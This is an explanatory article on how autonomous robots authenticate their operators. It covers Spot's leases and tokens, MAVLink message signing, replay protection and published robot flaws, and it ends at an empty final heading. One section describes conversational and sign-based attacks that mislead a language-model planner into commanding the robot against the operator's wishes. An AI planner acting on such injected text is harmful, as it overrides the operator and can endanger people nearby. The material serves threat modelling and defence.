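# Command authority and credential security in autonomous robots bound to a human operator

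## How a robot is tied to its operator

An autonomous robot is a machine that carries out physical tasks with some freedom to choose its own movements. Examples include drones, walking inspection robots, humanoids, household helpers and military vehicles. Their makers nearly always intend them to obey a particular operator, the person or organisation entitled to command the robot. Ordinary computer security (passwords, keys, encrypted radio) mostly ties the robot to its operator, along with some rules about whose orders count. The robot receives commands over a network and has no other way to identify who is entitled to send them, so if its rules recognise the wrong person, it will work just as well for that person.

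The running example is an invented steel plant that has bought a four-legged inspection robot. An engineer on the day shift, also invented, wants the robot to walk to the pump house and photograph a pressure gauge. The robot is Spot, from the US company Boston Dynamics, which publishes enough documentation to trace an order most of the way to the motors. The documentation is the company's own account of its design, which could fail in ways the company did not foresee. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024), the design aims to resist attackers on the network and most attackers with brief physical access, but someone with a stolen robot and unlimited time might still find a way to the data on it.

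### Three questions about one order

Suppose a robot receives the message "walk to the pump house". Authentication checks who sent it, and authorisation checks whether that sender may give this particular order. Whether the sender is in charge at that moment is a question of command authority, which is the right, under the robot's own rules, to have an order carried out.

Boston Dynamics' Spot robot treats an operator's identity, permissions and current control of the robot separately. A correct username and password establish the operator's identity. Each account has one of two roles. An administrator may configure the robot, while a plain user may only operate it, for instance by driving it or sending it to a location. An engineer logged in with a user account therefore cannot change the robot's settings. If two engineers with permission to drive both press "forward", only the one who holds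 the lease, a temporary and exclusive claim to command, can move the robot. According to Boston Dynamics' *Base Services*, every command that moves the robot requires the lease, even the command to stand up.

Who controls a robot matters even without hackers, because two well-meaning people with separate controllers can injure a third. The international standard for industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), lists "single-point-of-control" among its safety functions, in a different part of the document from cybersecurity.

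### Keys, signatures, certificates and tokens

Authentication depends on a credential, which here means whatever a commander presents as proof of identity. NIST, the US standards agency, defines the word more narrowly in its *Glossary*, as the record that ties an identity to such a proof, but the *Glossary*'s other definitions are suitable here.

The controller and the robot can share a secret key. The controller uses it to compute a short checksum over each message, and the robot repeats the computation. If the results match, the message came from someone with the key and nobody altered it on the way. This method is simple, but anyone who can check a message can also forge one, so a thief who extracts the key from the robot can issue commands as the controller.

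An operator can authenticate orders to a robot with a pair of mathematically related keys, one private and one public. The operator keeps the private key and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. The operator applies the private key to an order to make a digital signature, and anyone with the public key can verify that the signature belongs to that order. A robot that stores only the public key can recognise its operator's orders without being able to fake them.

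A signature does not hide the message or prevent replay, in which someone records a valid message and sends it again later. A signed order to walk to the pump house would still pass the signature check a week later, and the robot could obey it again unless the signed text includes a time limit or a number that never repeats.

A certificate shows whom a public key belongs to. A certificate authority, which both sides already trust, issues a document that ties a name to the key and signs it. Anyone who has the authority's own public key can verify the certificate.

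An access token saves the operator from sending a password with every message. After a successful login, the robot or a server issues the token, a string of characters that the controller attaches to each later request. Many tokens are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use without proving possession of a key.

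### From the engineer to the motors

The robot identifies the engineer only by a login. Spot requires a password of at least twelve characters and blocks logins for a minute after six consecutive failures. A successful login returns a token that lasts twelve hours and works only on that robot. After that, the plant relies on the engineer keeping the tablet, because a contractor who picked it up at lunch would be using the same token. Detecting the change would require the person giving an order to prove their identity again at that moment.

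The tablet is one of several possible controllers. According to Boston Dynamics' *Concepts*, a laptop, a cloud application or equipment attached to the robot can also send commands, as long as it has a network connection. The robot cannot detect what the engineer presses on the screen, so the plant relies on the tablet's software to send the command the engineer chose. A check at this point would have to establish that the tablet is running an unmodified copy of the application the plant installed. Spot applies this kind of check to its own software, which must pass cryptographic verification against the maker's keys before it runs.

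The command link is the radio or network path that carries orders to the robot and reports back. Boston Dynamics' *Networking* explains that Spot can act as its own Wi-Fi access point, join the plant's network, or connect by cable or cell modem. Spot encrypts the traffic with TLS, the protocol that also protects web pages, but encryption can't guarantee that a message arrives. The tablet should also verify that the robot's certificate leads back to Boston Dynamics' own certificate authority. Without that check, someone in between could pose as the robot and read or change the traffic despite the encryption. The certificate only proves the robot's identity to the engineer, so the robot still relies on the password and token to verify the engineer.

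The engineer may not be on site. Boston Dynamics' *Orbit* describes the maker's fleet software, which schedules missions and operates robots remotely, either from Amazon's cloud or from a server that the plant runs itself. A researcher at the steelmaker POSCO is quoted there as using it "to control the robots". A plant that uses Orbit trusts the server, every person with a suitable account and every program with a suitable token. Boston Dynamics' *Orbit API* lets a plant create tokens with different levels of authority. These are bearer tokens, so anyone who holds one can use it. The binding, which records the operator or account that the robot belongs to, must also be correct, because a secure login doesn't protect a robot that is bound to the wrong account.

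Boston Dynamics, which makes Spot, can also connect to customers' robots to service them. It says it does so only with advance notice and the customer's consent. The certificates for this access expire quickly, a log records which employee got access to which robot, and a plant can block the connection in normal operation. Boston Dynamics also holds the key that signs Spot's software, and a plant cannot opt out of that dependency. Nearly every check on the robot is done in software, so whoever controls the key decides what the robot checks.

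A valid token is not enough to move the robot. According to Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, the controlling program must also synchronise clocks with the robot, acquire the lease, maintain a software stop and switch on motor power. The clocks must match because commands carry expiry times, and the robot would reject orders from a tablet running an hour slow as already expired.

On a conventional mission, the robot repeats a route that someone at the plant has recorded. A planner is software, now often a language model, that instead turns an instruction into a sequence of robot actions. In the experiment described in Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics*, engineers asked a Google model in plain English to put the shoes by the front door on a rack. The model worked as "both the operator and the tablet". It processed camera images and called a fixed set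 of tools (go somewhere, take a picture, identify an object, grasp it, put it down), while Spot's existing software controlled the walking and gripping. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) shows a newer model using Spot's interfaces to fetch a snack.

The fixed tool list limits the model to the capabilities on it, but it does not establish that the engineer wanted a particular object moved to a particular place. The planner's calls reach the robot under a valid credential, whatever caused the model to make them.

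*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that a user authorises to take a package to Room 101. A malicious sign in the corridor gives the destination as Room 103. The robot can reach Room 103 without hitting anyone or breaking a speed limit, so the plan passes a safety check. The paper proposes treating the planner as a source of proposals that cannot enlarge its own authority, and running two independent tests on each proposed action. The first requires that action a is safe in state s, written S(s, a) = 1. The second requires that a belongs to Π(s, t), the set of actions that the operator's signed mission permits in state s at time t. The robot acts only if both tests pass. To apply the second test, the system also has to track provenance, a record of the channel through which each instruction or piece of data arrived, so that text read by a camera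 cannot overwrite a destination set by the operator. A signature alone guarantees none of this because, as Chepuri and Srivastava point out, a signed mission can itself be unsafe, badly written or far too broad.

The motors act last, and the operator's permission may no longer hold by then. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (2026) gives the example of an excavator that goes on to dump its load at a site the operator has closed since approving the job. The order was genuine and the permission was valid when the operator gave it, but the excavator is no longer authorized to dump there. A robot therefore needs some way to keep checking its authorization while it moves. Spot's software stop is a blunt way to do this. One or more registered devices must keep checking in, and the robot turns off its motors if any of them stops checking in or withdraws permission.

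### From steering to setting missions

How much of this traffic comes from the engineer depends on how much the robot does alone. Under direct remote control, the engineer watches through the cameras and steers continuously. *MOSAIC* (2026), which describes control software for mixed teams of robots, calls this driver-level control and puts two levels above it. At task level, the operator sends a robot to a chosen spot or triggers a prepared behaviour. At mission level, the robots work through a set of objectives themselves and drop back to a lower level when they need help.

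Supervised autonomy covers those upper levels. *Tele-Traversability* (2026) defines it as an arrangement in which the operator specifies the objectives and steps in for exceptional cases while the robot handles the navigation. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) shows how little freedom the robot can have under supervised autonomy. The operator picks out a rock by looking at it, but the arm doesn't move until the operator confirms the target. The arm then works out the approach, grasp and placement, but it never selects a goal.

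"Full autonomy" is a less precise term. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of work on robots driven by language models, applies it to robots that operate without direct human control, which leaves open whether a human can still intervene. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) distinguishes an agent that always acts alone but that a human can override from an agent with full autonomy in all conditions. This distinction is the one that matters for command authority, because the operator of the first kind of agent still has that authority but seldom uses it. *ARC* (2026), a proposed governance scheme for deployed robots, grades autonomy from A0 (remote control) to A5 (open autonomy). It deliberately provides no route to compliance for A5 because it judges that the available evidence cannot yet support operation without any supervision or limits. The proposal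 has no legal force, but this judgement is hard to fault for robots that work around people.

The plant's robot falls in the supervised band. Someone records a route once, then Boston Dynamics' software sends the robot out on chosen days and times, and the engineer reads the alerts. The decision to send it may also pass to software. In the announcement for *From AI Insights to Autonomous Action with Spot and Orbit 5.2* (2026), Boston Dynamics promises AI-driven workflows that deploy Spot when and where the site needs it. A mission could then begin without a person ordering it, and the engineer's role would be limited to setting the terms beforehand and being able to stop the robot.

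When a robot receives fewer orders, each one determines more of what it does. Boston Dynamics advises programmers to send short-lived commands and keep resending them, so that the robot stops if the controlling program fails. An intruder who inserts one false command into that stream can move the robot only briefly, but adding a false mission to the schedule gives the intruder control of the whole route every time the mission runs.

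### What a tight tie costs

Tying a robot strictly to its operator keeps strangers out, and an operator who sets the goals and can halt the robot will catch some of the planner's mistakes before they do damage. But an attacker then knows to target the operator's credentials.

An attacker can target the operator's credential. A robot that always obeys its operator will also obey anyone who holds the operator's token, and a copied bearer token works as well as the original. Expiry helps less than it seems to. Spot's tokens lapse after twelve hours, but a program with a valid token can exchange it for a new one without the password. This feature exists so that long-running applications don't have to ask a person to log in again.

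An attacker can also target the link between the robot and its operator. If the robot is designed to stop on a lost link (the state in which it can no longer hear its operator), anyone who can cut the link can stop the robot without stealing or forging anything. Stopping can also be hazardous. Boston Dynamics warns that abruptly cutting motor power makes Spot drop where it stands, and encourages developers to have it settle to the ground first. A ground robot can then wait for help, whereas a drone has to land somewhere. Designers can instead let the robot carry on through a lost link or decline orders that look wrong. This makes stolen tokens and jammed radios less useful to an attacker, but it relies more on the robot's own judgement, which the operator was there to check.

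## Who attacks the tie, from where, and how often it is weak

An attacker's most obvious goal would be a takeover of the steel plant's inspection robot, in which someone other than its operator controls it. A competitor might only want to watch through its cameras, and a blackmailer might want to stop it until the plant pays. A saboteur could send it to the wrong gauge while the engineer's screen shows a normal mission. An intruder who has already taken over might lock the engineer out to keep control.

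Better checks on commands help against only some of these attacks. An attacker doesn't need command authority to jam the link, or to watch the robot's video if it already goes to someone else's server. A plant has to decide which attackers it cares about before it can judge whether its robot is secure enough.

### Attackers and their aims

Most of what the public knows about attacks on robots comes from researchers who broke into them to show it could be done. One exception is a prank mentioned in Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI*, in which a remote hacker used Ecovacs robot vacuums to broadcast obscenities and racial slurs. According to IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), the security consultancy demonstrated in 2018 how robots could be used for extortion by infecting two SoftBank models, NAO and Pepper, with ransomware. The malware disrupted the robots' work and disabled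 the factory reset, so an owner could not simply wipe the robot.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) reports that states have also spied on robot manufacturers and their suppliers since late 2024. A manufacturer's network is a sensible place to look for signing keys and unpublished flaws, although spying on a manufacturer is not the same as commanding its robots.

The manufacturer is also a possible attacker, which is awkward because the robot has to trust it. Recorded Future describes research that found the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, sending sensor and status data to outside servers every 300 seconds without the operator's knowledge. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the researcher Makris wonders whether the company introduces its security flaws on purpose or through sloppy development, and adds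 that "both answers are equally bad". That is about right for a plant assessing its current exposure, but the motive matters more when the plant has to decide whether to trust the next update.

An insider and a malicious operator both have valid credentials. The insider, say an engineer with a grudge, misuses an account that the plant issued, and the plant can at least narrow that account's permissions. The robot's rules put nobody above the operator, so stronger authentication doesn't help when the operator is malicious.

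| Attacker | Main aim | Usual position | What supports the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | Seize the robot, or use it with a stolen tablet or token | Physical possession; the operator's device | Boston Dynamics concedes that a thief with unlimited time might get data off a stolen Spot |
| Prankster | Seize control for show | Internet; radio range | Slurs through Ecovacs vacuums, as Recorded Future describes |
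| Criminal | Stop the robot or lock the operator out, then demand money | Internet; local network | IOActive demonstrated ransomware on two models |
| Rival state | Watch; redirect the robot unnoticed | Internet; supply chain; radio range | Sabouri reports spying on robot makers |
| Insider | Any of these | Local network; the operator's device | A valid account passes the login check |
| Maker | Watch; keep a way in | Internet; software updates | Recorded Future describes data leaving the Unitree G1 |
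| Operator acting badly | Harm other people with the robot | The ordinary controls | The order is genuine, so authentication lets it through |

### Where the attacker stands

An attacker's position determines which checks they must get past. Someone within radio range can jam the command link or contact the robot's radios directly. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two ways to take full control of the Unitree humanoid, one of which starts over Bluetooth.

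An attacker on the local network can reach services that the maker expected only the operator's tablet to use. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes an advisory from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity agency, about Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. One flaw let an attacker on the local network cut off the operator and prevent them from regaining control. Another let a modified app join a live session without the operator noticing. The advisory lists no fix for either.

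An attacker working over the internet doesn't need to know where the robot is, and one mistake can expose a whole fleet. Fortune (2026) describes a man who extracted the token for his own DJI vacuum and found that the company's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that a researcher could access 13 million conversations.

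An attacker who physically possesses the robot has time and access to its ports. Sabouri describes an earlier flaw in the Vision 60, whose internal router reportedly gave a network address to any device plugged in. An attacker can also change the robot's surroundings without touching the robot, as with the false sign in Chepuri and Srivastava's corridor.

Attackers can also exploit the operator's own equipment. According to Sabouri, the Vision 60's Android app contained fixed Wi-Fi and login credentials, so anyone with a copy of the app could extract them. If the operator steers the robot through a headset, attackers can also target the operator's body.

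### A robot with a language model in the middle

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) examines these positions for one design. A ground robot sends sensor data to an edge server, a nearby computer that manages its missions. The server requests a plan from a language model in the cloud and turns the reply into commands. The paper draws one trust boundary around the server and another around the robot, and treats everything else as outside, including the operator, the cloud model and the physical world.

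The paper then examines the six places where data or actions cross a boundary. Four are on the path of an order: from the user to the server, from the server to the cloud model and back as a plan, from the server to the robot by radio, and from the robot into the physical world. The other two bring in video from a fixed camera on the site and data from outside services such as maps or weather reports. At each crossing, the paper applies STRIDE, a standard checklist of six threats: spoofing (false commands or signals that the system accepts as real), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), disclosure of information, denial of service, and gaining privileges one shouldn't have.

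Nagaraja and colleagues also separate attacks by method. Conventional attacks target computers and networks, for example by stealing a password, altering a command in transit or replaying an old one. Adversarial attacks use visual input that makes the vision software misclassify the scene, so it might miss a person or a barrier. Conversational attacks use text that leads the language model to plan something the operator never wanted.

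The right defence depends on the method of attack, because signatures can expose a forged or altered command but not a misled planner, whose commands still carry valid credentials. An attacker can also combine the methods. According to the paper, a stolen login lets an outsider send the planner instructions that it would otherwise receive only from authorised users, so a weak password makes an easily misled planner much more dangerous.

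The paper traces how misleading text could reach the motors from a user, from something in front of the fixed camera, or from an outside service that the cloud model consults. No component on any of these routes independently checks whether the plan is safe before the server sends it on, so the design relies on the language model to refuse. When the text comes from an outside service, the lookup can also happen entirely on the model provider's computers, which leaves the server with no record of it.

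No component in the design keeps a tamper-evident log, so after an accident the plant could not establish whether the engineer, the planner, a false sensor reading or an intruder was responsible. This would make it easier for an insider to avoid blame.

Nagaraja and colleagues analysed their own design without testing a physical robot, and cited published attacks to show that each route is plausible. The missing plan check is therefore a property of their design, and a plant that enforced Chepuri and Srivastava's two tests would close part of the gap. They leave out attackers who start with privileged access, attackers with state resources, and tampering with the language model's training.

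### The operator as part of the system

In a survey of remotely operated four-legged robots, Sabouri assumes different attackers. They range from opportunists who use published flaws and default passwords, to skilled people nearby with radio equipment, to state-backed groups that can get into the supply chain or the firmware. Sabouri assumes that nobody touches the robot while it is working, whereas Nagaraja and colleagues allow for someone who fits extra hardware between the camera and the computer. Neither list includes an administrator with a grudge, whom the steel plant would need to consider along with the attackers on both.

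Sabouri's survey draws on 130 publications, most of them from 2019 to 2025. It sorts attacks into six layers: perception, the operator's headset, communications, control signals, localisation, and the robot's networks and software. Sabouri counts only 15 sources as direct evidence from quadrupeds. Another 74 study other machines, such as cars and drones. A success rate for fooling a car's laser scanner may not hold for a walking robot.

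An attacker who can only interrupt the link could still injure a bystander if the robot has legs, because it must balance constantly and a delay of 50 milliseconds can make it miss its footing on stairs. A 50 kg robot moving at 3 metres per second carries 225 joules, about as much as a 15 kg weight that has fallen a metre and a half.

Sabouri's survey ranks the defences by technology readiness level, a nine-point scale that runs from a basic principle to a system proven in the field. Protections for communications score 7 to 9. Those for perception and for the operator score 3 to 5, which mostly means laboratory work, so Sabouri finds the widest gap there. He also ranks eight research gaps by priority. A high score doesn't mean a given maker uses the defence. When INCIBE disclosed an earlier set of flaws in the Vision 60 in 2025, the robot's control channel reportedly had neither encryption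 nor authentication.

The operator counts as a component because, under remote control, the robot's next movement depends on what a person sees and how quickly they react. Virtual-reality headsets increase the risk. An attacker who delays or distorts the picture can make the wearer ill enough to steer badly, without touching the robot's software, and false readings on the display can prompt a command that is authentic but wrong. Headsets may also leak credentials. In an experiment Sabouri cites, researchers inferred typed words from the wearer's head movements, and the right word was among their top five guesses 82% of the time.

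Sabouri warns that many demonstrations of attacks on perception and operators had fewer than 50 trials, and that much of the evidence on sickness comes from virtual reality users in general. The plant's engineer, who reads alerts on an ordinary screen, has little reason to worry about headsets. False displays are a greater concern because they could work on any screen. Nagaraja and colleagues note that altered status messages could hide unsafe behaviour from the operator, who would then see no reason to step in.

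### How common the weaknesses are

The best recent figures on how often makers leave robots open to attack come from the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON. On 2 December 2026 it launched a database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

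Of the 1,134 records the group assessed, 897 (79.1%) describe flaws that attackers could exploit over a network or from nearby, for instance by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only eight require someone to touch the hardware. The rest presumably require existing access to the machine's software.

Of the 255 robot-specific records, the group found that attackers could exploit 167 (65.5%) over a network with no login and no action by the user. It found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. It judged that 81 of the records could seriously affect physical safety, but stressed that this was its own analysis and not a record of proven attacks.

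The figure for flaws that need no login is the most important one here. If the robot doesn't require keys, tokens or certificates, protecting them won't stop an attacker, who can connect without them.

These are shares of known flaws, though, not of robots. Researchers can only report on products they can obtain, and a remote takeover attracts more attention than a local bug. A flaw in a robot with a dozen owners counts as much as one in a vacuum with half a million. A single advisory can also add several records, and INCIBE's latest one on the Vision 60 would add three, one for each numbered flaw. A lack of published flaws is weak evidence that a robot is secure. Sabouri found none for ANYmal, a Swiss inspection robot, but also found no independent security audit of it.

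Counts of flaws don't measure how many attacks have taken place, because a flaw may go unused for years and a victim may never notice an intrusion or may not report it. Some of the 128 robot flaws without a confirmed fix may have been fixed without an announcement. Estimating the attack rate would require incident reports, logs from working robots and the number of robots in service. The people who built the database also have an interest in the subject. The security firm VicOne helped to build it, and researchers from VicOne's LAB R7 organise the related Robotic Hacking Village. That is no reason to doubt the arithmetic, but the group chose what to count and how to classify it.

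IOActive's researchers examined particular products in depth. In 2017 they found nearly 50 flaws in more than a dozen robots from makers including SoftBank and Universal Robots. In 2026, with the Spanish company Alias Robotics, they found 38 in three consumer products: a lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window cleaner. They rated 16 of these flaws critical and 14 high.

That is fewer than four flaws per robot in 2017 and almost thirteen in 2026, but the products and tools were different, so the increase doesn't show that robots have become three times worse. In 2026 an AI agent did most of the analysis, starting with only a product's name and access to the device. IOActive argues that such agents remove the need for expertise, which used to give robots some protection. Specialists guided this agent, so the experiment is better evidence that experts can work faster than that a beginner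 could succeed alone, though models have improved a good deal since the paper came out in March. As finding flaws takes less effort, the number recorded will probably rise even if robots become no less secure.

The kinds of flaw have hardly changed. In 2017 IOActive found unencrypted traffic, unsigned updates and network services that required no login. It found none of the basic protections against these flaws in the three products from 2026. The exoskeleton accepted motor commands from strangers up to 70 metres away. The lawnmowers all carried the same built-in credentials. Starting from one mower, the testers reached the maker's server, counted 267 connected machines and confirmed that they could command any of them.

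IOActive also describes a poor response from makers. Four of the six it contacted in 2017 replied, two promised fixes that never came, and one flaw was patched more than a year later. In 2026 Hypershell, which makes the exoskeleton, answered that it was not pursuing reports from outside researchers. Other makers did better that year. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Unitree added a missing ownership check to its cloud service before the researcher who found the gap published his work, and SharkNinja fixed a flaw in its vacuums on its own servers, so owners had nothing to install.

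## Proving that a command came from the operator

Attackers can exploit many published robot flaws without logging in, because the robot carries out any command that arrives in the right format. Researchers at the University of Washington gave an early demonstration on Raven II, a surgical research robot whose arms a surgeon moves from a console over a network. In *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015), Bonaci, Herron and colleagues describe how they interfered with that connection while people used the arms to move rubber blocks around a board.

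Each packet from the console carried a sequence number, and the robot ignored packets with outdated numbers. This check filtered out late packets but did not verify who had sent them. The researchers could alter the surgeon's movements or take over the arms completely. When they took over, the robot discarded the surgeon's own packets as stale. They could also halt the robot with a single packet, because its safety software stopped the arms whenever a command would have moved them too far, regardless of who sent it.

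A robot can check that a command came from its operator by using a secret the two share, as drones can under the MAVLink protocol, or by checking certificates, as robots built on the ROS 2 software framework can. Both protections are off by default.

### Thirteen extra bytes

MAVLink is the message format that many drones use to exchange data with a ground station, the laptop or tablet from which a person flies them. Suppose the steel plant buys a drone to inspect its chimneys, and the drone runs PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. Under version 2 of the protocol, the sender can add 13 bytes to each message. MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* divides them like this:

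| Field | Size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Link ID | 1 byte | A number for the channel, such as a particular radio |
| Timestamp | 6 bytes (48 bits) | Time since 1 January 2015, in steps of 10 microseconds |
| Signature | 6 bytes (48 bits) | The result of a calculation that needs the secret key |

The ground station computes the signature with the following formula, in which each plus sign joins two pieces of data end to end:

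signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(secret key + header + payload + CRC + link ID + timestamp)

SHA-256 is a hash function, which reduces any input to a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing any part of the input gives an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to recover a random 32-byte key from the fingerprint. The header identifies the sender and the kind of message, and the payload holds the order. The CRC is a checksum that catches accidental damage. Lee, Hwang and colleagues point out in *Performance Analysis of Signing Algorithms and Integrity Enhancement Techniques for MAVLink* that it can't stop a forger because it uses no secret.

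This signature is a checksum computed with a shared key, not a public-key signature. The drone recomputes it with its own copy of the key and discards any message whose signature doesn't match.

Six bytes is short for a cryptographic check, but an attacker who lacks the key and fills in the field at random has only one chance in 2^48, or about 281 trillion, of succeeding on each attempt. At 1,000 attempts a second, success would take about 8,900 years on average. A faster connection would allow more attempts, but the drone still has to check each one. Lee and colleagues measured about 1.4 microseconds per check in a simulation of PX4. At that speed, a drone that did nothing but check forgeries would take about 12 years on average to accept one, and its operator would presumably notice the attack before then.

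These figures assume that the key is hard to guess, but MAVLink also lets users create a key by hashing a phrase they type in. An eavesdropper who has recorded a signed message can test likely phrases against it without sending the drone anything, and so could find a guessable phrase quickly. MAVLink's documentation advises developers to strip signatures from log files so that attackers can't collect them in bulk.

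### Old orders and slow clocks

The timestamp protects against replay. The sender must raise it by at least one step for every message on a link. The drone stores the latest timestamp from each stream, which is one combination of sending system, component within that system, and link ID. It discards a message if the signature is wrong, if the timestamp is older than the last one from the same stream, or if the timestamp is more than a minute behind the drone's own. If an intruder records "start the motors" and sends it again later, the drone discards it because the ground station has since sent newer messages. The intruder can't update the timestamp without making the signature invalid.

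When the drone receives a stream for the first time, for instance because a second ground station has connected, it has no earlier timestamp from that stream to compare. It then accepts any correctly signed message whose timestamp is up to one minute behind its own. If the drone has restarted and lost its record of a stream, an intruder could therefore replay an order from that stream whose timestamp is still within that limit.

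The one-minute limit works only if the drone's clock is accurate. A drone may have no clock that runs while the power is off, so it relies on a saved timestamp until GPS supplies the time. MAVLink recommends saving one at least every minute, and *C Message Signing (mavgen)* calls this storage critical to the security of the scheme. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, the autopilot saves the timestamp when someone installs a key and again during an orderly shutdown, but most people switch a drone off by pulling out the battery. The saved time may then be months old. Unless another source corrects the clock at start-up, a message recorded during those months would not be more than a minute behind it, so the drone could accept the recording until a genuine message moves the clock forward.

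The link ID prevents an attacker from recording an order on one radio link, such as an order to switch off the motors, and replaying it on another. This works only if all the drone's links share one record of the streams. PX4 version 1.18 fixed a flaw that let the autopilot accept a message replayed on a different link. If two ground stations choose the same link ID, the drone treats their messages as a single stream and rejects many genuine orders as old.

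Genuine commands sent over UDP, a common network protocol, can also arrive out of order, and the drone drops a late one just as it would drop a replay. In *Dropping signed packets on transports that don't guarantee packet order*, a discussion among users of the ArduPilot autopilot, one participant passed on a proposal to tolerate 10 seconds of lateness. Someone argued in reply that discarding late messages was safer over the air. That seems right for steering commands, since a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 150 metres in 10 seconds.

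The software may also fail to apply the rules as written. *Exploiting the Vulnerabilities in MAVLink Protocol for UAV Hijacking* (Du, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reports one loophole in how the ground station software Mission Planner updates its key and another in how simulated ArduPilot drones handle invalid timestamps. Experiments in a controlled testbed showed that such flaws could let malicious messages through.

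Signing doesn't hide the messages, so anyone who can receive them can read the drone's position and its whole mission. Authentication was deliberately given priority over encryption. A developer posting as lm (2013), in *RFC*, argued that authentication would bring most of the safety benefits and that encryption could come later, possibly by wrapping MAVLink in an established protocol. Leaving the messages readable is reasonable for a chimney inspection, but a police drone may need to keep its position secret.

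### Off until someone installs a key

PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* describes open links as intentional for development and testing, and makes whoever builds the finished drone responsible for securing them. Signing requires a key, and a maker that shipped every drone with the same key would repeat the mistake of the lawnmowers with identical built-in credentials. Turning signing on may also make an older ground station or camera unusable, because MAVLink software that doesn't support signing has to drop signed messages.

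Processing overhead is a weaker reason for leaving out signing. Lee and colleagues report that many developers have done so for this reason, but in their simulation signing made a negligible difference to processor and memory use. They also connected a legitimate and a malicious ground station to the same simulated drone. It accepted commands from both when signing was off, but rejected those from the malicious station when signing was on.

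A stranger who connects over an unauthenticated link has the same control over the robot as the operator. The PX4 project warns that any device able to send messages over such a link can upload a mission, change flight settings, delete files, open a command shell or crash the drone. PX4 leaves the link unauthenticated by default, and on 31 March 2026 this flaw was listed as CVE-2026-1579 in the public catalogue of security flaws. CVE's *PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026) credits Dolev Aviv of the company Cyviation with the report and rates the severity at 9.8 and 9.3 out of 10 under two versions of the standard scale.

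The entry describes a default setting, not a coding mistake. It lists only a simulator build of version 1.16.0 as affected, but its description fits any PX4 drone without signing enabled. The remedy it gives is for operators to turn on signing for every link except USB. An old drone may need newer software first, since Lee and colleagues had to implement signing themselves for PX4 1.14.3.

CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency's advisory on the flaw, lists transport, emergency services and the defence industry as the sectors concerned. CISA had received no reports of public attacks aimed at the flaw when it issued the advisory. The high scores reflect how little an attacker needs and how much damage is possible, not how often anyone has tried an attack.

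The ground station installs a key by sending it to the drone in a setup message with a starting timestamp. ArduPilot's *Packet Signing* warns that the key travels in plain text, so anyone listening at that moment can copy it. MAVLink recommends sending it only over a secure connection, such as a USB cable.

PX4 used to ignore signing setup messages from anywhere but USB so that an attacker could not change the key remotely. Version 1.18, the current stable release, accepts them on any link, so any ground station that follows the MAVLink standard can set up signing without PX4-specific steps. To protect an existing key, PX4 now requires the sender to sign any change with the current key, and it refuses changes while the drone is armed (its motors are enabled).

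Until the first key is installed, the drone has nothing to check a setup message against. A stranger who reaches it before the operator does can install a key and lock out the operator's ground station. The stranger could already have given the drone any order, but the key remains after a restart, and the operator has to delete it from the drone's memory card. PX4 therefore advises operators to install the key over a trusted connection before using the drone on an untrusted one. Dropping the USB rule still reduced security slightly, because the rule also protected owners who never read this advice.

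Message signing in ArduPilot and PX4 does not protect a drone against someone who has physical access to it. According to *MAVLink2 Signing*, ArduPilot exempts USB from signing, so an owner who has lost the key can replace it over a cable, but so can anyone else. PX4 checks signatures on USB too, but a thief can read the key from the memory card or disable signing by removing the card.

Even with signing on, PX4 accepts a few kinds of message unsigned because some equipment can't sign. These include heartbeats, the regular signals that show a device is present. A forged heartbeat contains no command, but it could presumably make a lost connection appear active. PX4 also accepts unsigned reports of nearby aircraft, though only on a link configured for a traffic receiver. If it accepted them on every link, a stranger could report nonexistent aircraft for the drone to avoid. On ArduPilot, signing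 doesn't protect a port that still uses version 1 of MAVLink.

### Encrypting the whole link

An operator can instead protect the connection underneath MAVLink with an encrypted radio or a virtual private network (VPN). With authenticated encryption, this hides and authenticates everything on the link, including traffic that isn't MAVLink. The PX4 project regards signing as optional on such a link, and points out that this approach uses standard, reviewed cryptography, whereas nobody has audited PX4's own implementation of signing. In *Message Signing In PX4*, John asked whether the project planned to add signing, and a PX4 developer called Dagar replied that it would be better to encrypt the connection.

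Encryption at this level keeps outsiders out but doesn't distinguish between the devices inside. If the plant puts the drone, the ground station and a contractor's laptop on one VPN, the laptop can send commands to the drone if the drone accepts unsigned messages. Requiring signatures would prevent this unless the laptop also had the key. Signing also protects other equipment on board, because PX4 won't forward a message that fails the signature check. A plant that will use only one of the two should probably choose the encrypted link, since it also covers the video, but the two can be used together and signing adds little overhead.

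Bonaci and colleagues found that encrypting and authenticating the surgeon's commands to Raven II added little overhead and would have prevented many of their attacks. Encrypting video was harder, because it involves far more data and the surgeon needs to see the picture without delay. Faster processors have probably made this easier since 2015, and the plant's Spot already encrypts its traffic as standard.

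### The price of a longer signature

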